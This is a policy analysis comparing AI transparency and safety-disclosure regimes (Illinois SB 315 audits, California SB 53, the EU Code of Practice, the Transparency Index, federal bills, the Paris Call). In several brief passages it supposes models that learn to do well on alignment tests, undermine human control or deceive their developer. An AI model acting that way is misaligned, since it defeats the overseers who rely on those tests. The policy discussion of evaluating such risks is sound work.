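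METR's reviews are evidence against the strongest version of this criticism. METR found Anthropic's published evidence inadequate in May, and in October it found the company's case against misalignment inadequate in a review that Anthropic could have blocked. But both times METR agreed that the risk was low. Nobody knows what Anthropic would do with a review that concluded one of its models was too dangerous to use, and if a company vetoed such a review, the public might never find out.

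A legal duty to be audited helps because a developer in Illinois can replace its auditor but can't go without one. The state could strengthen this duty by assigning auditors or by requiring companies to explain publicly why they dismiss an auditor. Either would be more useful than banning all social ties between auditors and developers, which would exclude many of the few people able to do the hardest work.

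The most fundamental objection is the lack of agreed criteria. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar point about a proposed federal framework. There are no agreed methods even for evaluating dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and biology, and under the proposal CAISI would develop them later with the companies it was evaluating.

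Illinois largely avoids this difficulty by having auditors check each company against its own framework. An auditor doesn't need to know how to measure loss of control to establish whether a company ran a test it promised. The objection applies much more to the Accord, whose auditors have to decide whether controls are "working", and to reviews like METR's, which assess the risk itself. Such reviews are still worth doing, since METR was able to identify a miscounted survey answer and unsupported reasoning without an agreed measure of danger, but the objection is a good reason not to reduce their conclusions to a simple pass or fail.

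Cotra proposes publishing the evidence, because researchers can't develop safety standards from judgements they can't examine. Anthropic's redactions in November show how difficult this will be when the best evidence is also commercially valuable. Where a company can't publish, it could show the same material to two or three evaluators who work separately and let each publish its conclusion. If they disagreed, readers would know that the hidden evidence was open to dispute. With a single reviewer, readers learn this only if the reviewer volunteers it, as METR did.

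## What the cases share, where they differ, and why no common standard has been agreed

A large developer that sells the same model in Europe and the United States must describe its training data in two formats and its safety tests in at least two more. It must also report serious incidents to different officials by different deadlines. These duties overlap a good deal, but no government, company or standards body has managed to merge them.

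### The cases side by side

The White House Accord is too brief to compare with the others in detail. The rest differ mainly in these ways:

| Standard | Subject | Audience | Level of detail | Secrets | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dun & Bradstreet ruling | One automated decision | The person affected | Enough to understand and contest it | An authority or court weighs each claim | An authority or court, after a complaint |
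| IEEE 7001 | A machine's behaviour | Five groups, graded separately | Rises from level 0 to level 5 | Certifiers can see more than the public | An assessor |
| EU documentation form | How the developer built the model | Authorities on request, downstream providers | Short answers, rounded numbers | Drafters decided in advance for each entry | The AI Office, if it asks |
| EU training-data summary | Training data | The public | Large datasets and top crawled domains | Exact sizes and proportions stay out | The AI Office, for completeness |
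| California's AB 2013 | Training data | The public | A "high-level summary" of twelve items | No provision for redaction | No regular check |
| STREAM | Tests for dangerous abilities | Readers of system cards | 28 criteria | An independent party sees what the public can't | That party, and anyone who grades the report |
| EU Model Report | Tests, safeguards and the decision to release | The AI Office, with a summary for the public in some cases | Full results and random samples | Almost no redactions for the AI Office | The AI Office |
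| California's SB 53 | How a company manages catastrophic risk | The public, and the state for internal use | Largely up to the company | The company redacts and gives reasons | The attorney general, if something looks wrong |
| RAND security levels | Protection of model weights | Anyone the company tells | A single number | Defences stay secret | No scheme yet |
| Incident rules | Serious harm, breaches or loss of control | Mostly regulators | An account of what happened | Mostly confidential | Regulators, afterwards |
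| Illinois's SB 315 | Whether a company follows its framework | Depends on the act's publication rules | Follows the company's own promises | The auditor sees more than the public | An independent auditor, every year |

Disclosures usually become less detailed as the audience grows. The AI Office can read random samples of a model's answers, while a biologist in Lisbon may get a short summary or nothing. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling is an exception, since it gives an ordinary customer quite specific information. Disclosing this information is fairly safe because it mainly concerns her own case.

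The standards also differ on who decides what is secret. In California, a developer may redact part of its safety framework but has no right to redact its training-data summary. Developers report the size of their training data to the AI Office as a figure with two significant digits and to Californians as a general range. A company's lawyers therefore have to argue separately for each document which facts are confidential.

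The standards are weakest on verification. Only Illinois requires annual outside audits, and those don't start until 2028. Under most of the others, a check happens only after someone complains, becomes suspicious or asks for a document.

### What nine frameworks have in common

The standards for severe risks are the most alike. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine of them: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments of 2024, and Anthropic's proposal for legislators. Three of the state bills are now law, in California, New York and Illinois. California's Governor Newsom vetoed a fourth, SB 1047, and the other two, in Michigan and Massachusetts, had not passed by June 2026.

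All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted or summarised version of it, assess what their models could do, and reduce the risks they find. All except Anthropic's framework include security measures. Only the Seoul commitments and the final RAISE Act lack whistleblower protections.

CSIS regards this as an emerging consensus and attributes it partly to the people involved. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani helped lead another of those groups and co-wrote the California report on which SB 53 is based. The same handful of companies lobbied on nearly all the texts. Because the nine frameworks were not drafted independently, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The drafters may have settled on the four duties because companies already performed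 them and wouldn't oppose them.

The frameworks differ much more in what they cover. The American bills cover roughly the same dangers as SB 53, although some leave out loss of control. The EU Code adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The definitions of harm differ even more. Current American bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 or 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, while in the EU one death can count as a serious incident.

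Suppose a patient in Lyon and another in Los Angeles die after following bad medical advice from a leading model. The developer would have to report the Lyon death under the Code if the advice caused it. It probably wouldn't have to report the Los Angeles death under SB 53, which covers a single death only if it resulted from something like loss of control or stolen weights.

The frameworks also place duties on different organisations. SB 1047 would have covered companies that rent out computing power as well as developers. Illinois places duties on auditors, who can face penalties. CSIS worries that this could deter independent researchers, who often do audits. That concern seems reasonable for a two-person research group, though less so for a large accounting firm.

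### Which models count

Most of these laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. The EU's basic duties start at 10²³ operations and its strictest ones at 10²⁵, and the AI Office can also add a smaller model that it considers dangerous. California and New York use 10²⁶. Someone who knows two facts about a model can estimate its position with a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

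Parameters are mostly weights, and the active ones are those the model uses for a given token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. The factor of 6 comes from training, which takes about two operations per active parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

For a model with 400 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text, the estimate is

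6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵

This is about seven times the EU's threshold for its strictest duties but below California's. If the developer then uses another 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model further, for example on programming problems, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁶. California counts later training too, so the model is then past both thresholds.

The total exceeds California's threshold by only 2%. An outsider who guessed 380 billion active parameters instead of 400 billion would calculate about 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations and conclude that SB 53 didn't apply. Outside estimates are usually much rougher, because developers seldom publish the number of parameters, the number of tokens or the amount of later training.

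Outsiders disagree about which companies the laws cover. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS concludes that SB 53's rules for large developers would in practice apply only to xAI and OpenAI. But Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) predicted that a federal draft bill would impose audits on Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well. The draft's definitions may explain part of that difference.

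Anthropic's behaviour suggests that the shorter list is wrong. The company published a compliance framework for SB 53 before the act took effect, so it probably expected the act to cover it. SB 53 also counts models that a company has only started to train, and Epoch AI can't easily make estimates for models it doesn't know about.

SB 53 uses training compute to decide which developers are covered but doesn't require anyone to publish that figure. California could remove much of this uncertainty by making each developer state publicly whether it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A yes or no would give competitors almost no information.

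Compute may be the wrong test even if the figure is exact. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. An early version of New York's law tried to address this by covering models distilled from larger ones, probably with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in mind. But developers could make small, capable models in other ways, and the final law dropped the provision. The EU can add individual models, which is more flexible but depends on the AI Office noticing the right ones.

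### Weak incentives

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best evidence on how much companies disclose when disclosure is mostly voluntary. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, which cover what goes into a model, the model itself, and how people use it. Twelve of the indicators concern only how the company acquired its data. Seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six, partly using an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. Companies could then discuss their scores and disclose more.

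The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

New indicators and newly included companies account for part of the fall. The four newcomers, xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26), all did badly, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, roughly halving the fall. This comparison is still imperfect, because the 2024 average included five companies that the 2025 edition didn't score.

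But some companies did disclose less. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the team. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

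Stanford HAI attributes the scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, not to industry-wide incentives. That fits the large gap between IBM and xAI, and it also explains why the market hasn't produced a standard. If most customers rewarded openness and punished secrecy, more companies would have scores close to IBM's, and xAI would have had to improve.

The five large developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. This is a plausible guess based on only five companies. A company with those incentives would probably accept a common standard set at about its current level of disclosure and resist one that demanded much more.

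Developers have also faced few consequences for breaking voluntary promises. CSIS mentions a tracker in which the Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, grades companies on the Seoul commitments. Anthropic received a B– and other leading developers a C or worse.

The index's scores date from December 2025, before SB 53 took effect and before the AI Office could fine anyone. The later rush to publish training-data summaries in Europe suggests that legal deadlines get developers to disclose more than rankings do.

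### Methods and standards that aren't ready

A common standard for safety tests requires some agreement on how to run them, but there is little. Companies choose their own tests, count refusals in different ways and use different names for levels of danger. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, a problem that affects nearly every comparison. A shared template could therefore list a score affected by this overlap beside an unaffected one as if the two were comparable.

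A common reporting standard is possible without common tests, because a developer can state its sample size and what it knows about overlap whichever test it uses.

A single government tester could also apply the same methods to several companies' models. CSIS reports that CAISI, which already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, has signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But outsiders will learn little from this while the government's testing framework stays private.

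Technical standards in Europe are also late. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI systems. The original deadline was April 2025, but the work continued into 2026. Committees at such bodies work by consensus, which takes time even when the subject has not changed in decades. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

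The lack of formal standards affects general-purpose models less because their developers can use the Code of Practice until those standards exist. It most affects a company that builds a hiring tool on one of these models, which still has to guess what the authorities will accept even though the model's developer has a form to fill in.

### Companies that stayed out

Meta refused to sign the EU Code when the Commission published it in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that other parts would harm innovation and the copyright rules overreached. Google signed the whole Code but warned that requirements that exposed trade secrets could slow AI in Europe.

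Kaplan's second objection has some basis. The Act lets a developer evaluate its own model, whereas the Code requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer can't find anyone suitable. CSIS reports that other companies made the same complaint, while Bengio insisted that developers shouldn't "grade their own homework".

The first objection is harder to accept, because showing compliance seems more uncertain without the Code than with it. Meta may have preferred that uncertainty to making specific promises. xAI's objection to the copyright rules is at least consistent with its lawsuit over California's training-data law.

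Chinese developers are mostly absent too. None was among the Code's first signatories in 2025, and neither China nor a Chinese company signed the Paris declaration of November 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights, so anyone can run the models, but both companies scored poorly in the index and disclose little about how they made them.

Exceptions include Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments when it was called Zhipu, and MiniMax, which published a training-data summary for the EU. China also requires many public chatbots to have a security assessment and be registered with the authorities. A Chinese developer may therefore tell foreign customers very little even though it tells its own government a great deal. This makes agreement harder elsewhere, because American companies can argue that disclosure helps rivals who don't disclose anything in return. That argument is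 convincing for training methods but not for sample sizes or incident reports.

Competition law is the obstacle with the least evidence behind it. In both the EU and the United States, rivals that agree to limit what they sell, or that exchange sensitive commercial plans, risk fines or lawsuits. If five developers agreed to hold back any model that failed a common test, a competition authority might object. An agreement about which facts to publish is much safer, since it gives buyers more information, and companies in many industries write technical standards together. The signatories of the White House Accord plan to meet regularly about safety standards, so their lawyers evidently don't think the risk is too great. The law may well discourage joint limits on releases, but it doesn't explain why companies can't use the same words for the same level of biological risk.

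### Dropped audits and a hostile White House

Legislators have retreated most often on outside audits. New York's RAISE Act originally required independent evaluation, which companies fought fiercely, and the final version omits it. The final version also omits a ban on deploying models that posed too high a risk. SB 53 lost its audit requirement too. Illinois kept its requirement, and Michigan's bill includes one, though CSIS thinks Michigan's may not survive.

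Any common standard would have to settle whether to require audits. A standard without them would leave Illinois to give up its law or remain an exception, while a standard with them would revive the opposition that got audits removed in New York and California.

The federal government has meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting AI funding for states with burdensome rules. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws that summer but dropped it. In December 2025 an executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light federal law that would override state laws.

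Illinois still enacted SB 315 seven months after the executive order. CSIS also notes that state laws pursue several of the Action Plan's own goals, such as better evaluation and protection against misuse. But the threat of a federal override can weaken a state law even if the override never comes. A company that expects SB 53 to be overridden within a year or two has little reason to do much more than the act requires.

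### Attempts at agreement

The closest thing to a common international reporting form is a questionnaire that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched in February 2025. It covers how companies follow the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for advanced AI, which the G7 governments agreed on in 2023. The questions deal with subjects such as risk assessment, security, incidents and the labelling of AI-made content. The first 20 organisations to report that spring included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

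Every company answers the same questions, so readers know where to look. But participation is voluntary, the answers are mostly descriptive, and the OECD doesn't verify them. Two companies could both describe their testing as rigorous without giving comparable figures.

The Frontier Model Forum is a narrower effort. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. It publishes guidance on safety frameworks and tests, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Its members have technical knowledge that legislators lack, which makes it a useful place to draft test methods. They also have an interest in keeping any standard close to what they already do, and the people a standard is meant to inform have no vote in the Forum.

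The newest international attempt at a common standard is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to "publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format". They also want a public repository for material such as test results, and a shared way to classify incidents. Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks.

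If the signatories carried this out, readers of system cards would get the standard format for test results that they now lack, and a shared classification of incidents could bring the European and American rules closer together. But the declaration doesn't include a format, set a deadline or name a body to write the format. Developers have to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also promise to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the differences between countries could remain.

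*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

Even the number of signatories is uncertain. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies, while Government.nl lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) says the declaration is still open to new signatories, which probably accounts for the extra governments. That doesn't explain why the Japanese company Sakana AI appears on only one of the lists.

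The most detailed attempt in the United States began in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

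In July they introduced the part on advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes its main terms. The bill uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California and would require large developers to publish safety frameworks. A senior Department of Commerce official would set minimum requirements for those frameworks, and the largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports.

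On paper, the FRONTIER Act is stronger than SB 53 in two important respects. Companies couldn't satisfy it with a vague framework if the official wrote good minimum requirements, and licensed outsiders would examine how the biggest companies manage risk. But *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. SB 53 gives them one, so the override could remove an existing protection.

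Other proposals take different approaches. A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In November, three House members from both parties released an outline for another bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) predicted a difficult path for any such law, partly because the White House was sceptical of strict requirements for companies.

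### One standard or many

Supporters of a single standard argue that separate rules make little sense for products that people use everywhere. In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan wrote that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines". One purpose of the FRONTIER Act is to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to a summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

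The American state laws are similar enough that a developer that already writes a framework for California doesn't need to start again for New York, so the cost of complying with several of them is easy to exaggerate. The EU's rules are a bigger burden because they cover more models and more kinds of harm and require different forms. A US federal law wouldn't reduce that burden unless Congress copied part of the EU's system, which looks very unlikely.

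The patchwork is a more serious problem for readers, because they can't easily compare companies that report in different formats. Yet several laws can also inform the public better than one, because a stricter public disclosure rule benefits people outside the place that adopted it. For example, anyone in California can read a summary that a developer publishes for the EU, including any datasets it names. A confidential report to the AI Office, however strict, does little for a hospital in Ohio because the hospital can't read it.

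The main argument against agreeing on a common standard now is that it would make today's weak practice permanent. The state laws provide some evidence for this. CSIS suggests that the final, less controversial version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it. New York gave up some stronger provisions in doing so. If this can happen while states are free to set their own rules, a federal law that forbids them to go further could entrench a weak standard much more firmly.

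In a coalition letter that ARI (2026) published in September, the signatories instead ask the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states can exceed. A federal minimum would keep the benefit of a shared baseline without ending experiments like the one in Illinois. Companies would still face some differences between states, so it wouldn't fully satisfy those who want a single set of rules. But a bad minimum would do limited harm, much less than a bad federal maximum could.

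The fear of locking in poor practice is also much stronger for some parts of a standard than for others. Nobody knows yet which test best shows whether a model would deceive its developer, so any test written into law today would probably be a poor choice. There seems to be little risk in having every developer declare whether it has crossed a compute threshold, give the sample size and margin of error for each safety test, and use the same categories for incidents. Governments could agree on those items while still disagreeing about audits, and adding to a short common form later would be easier than replacing eleven different ones.
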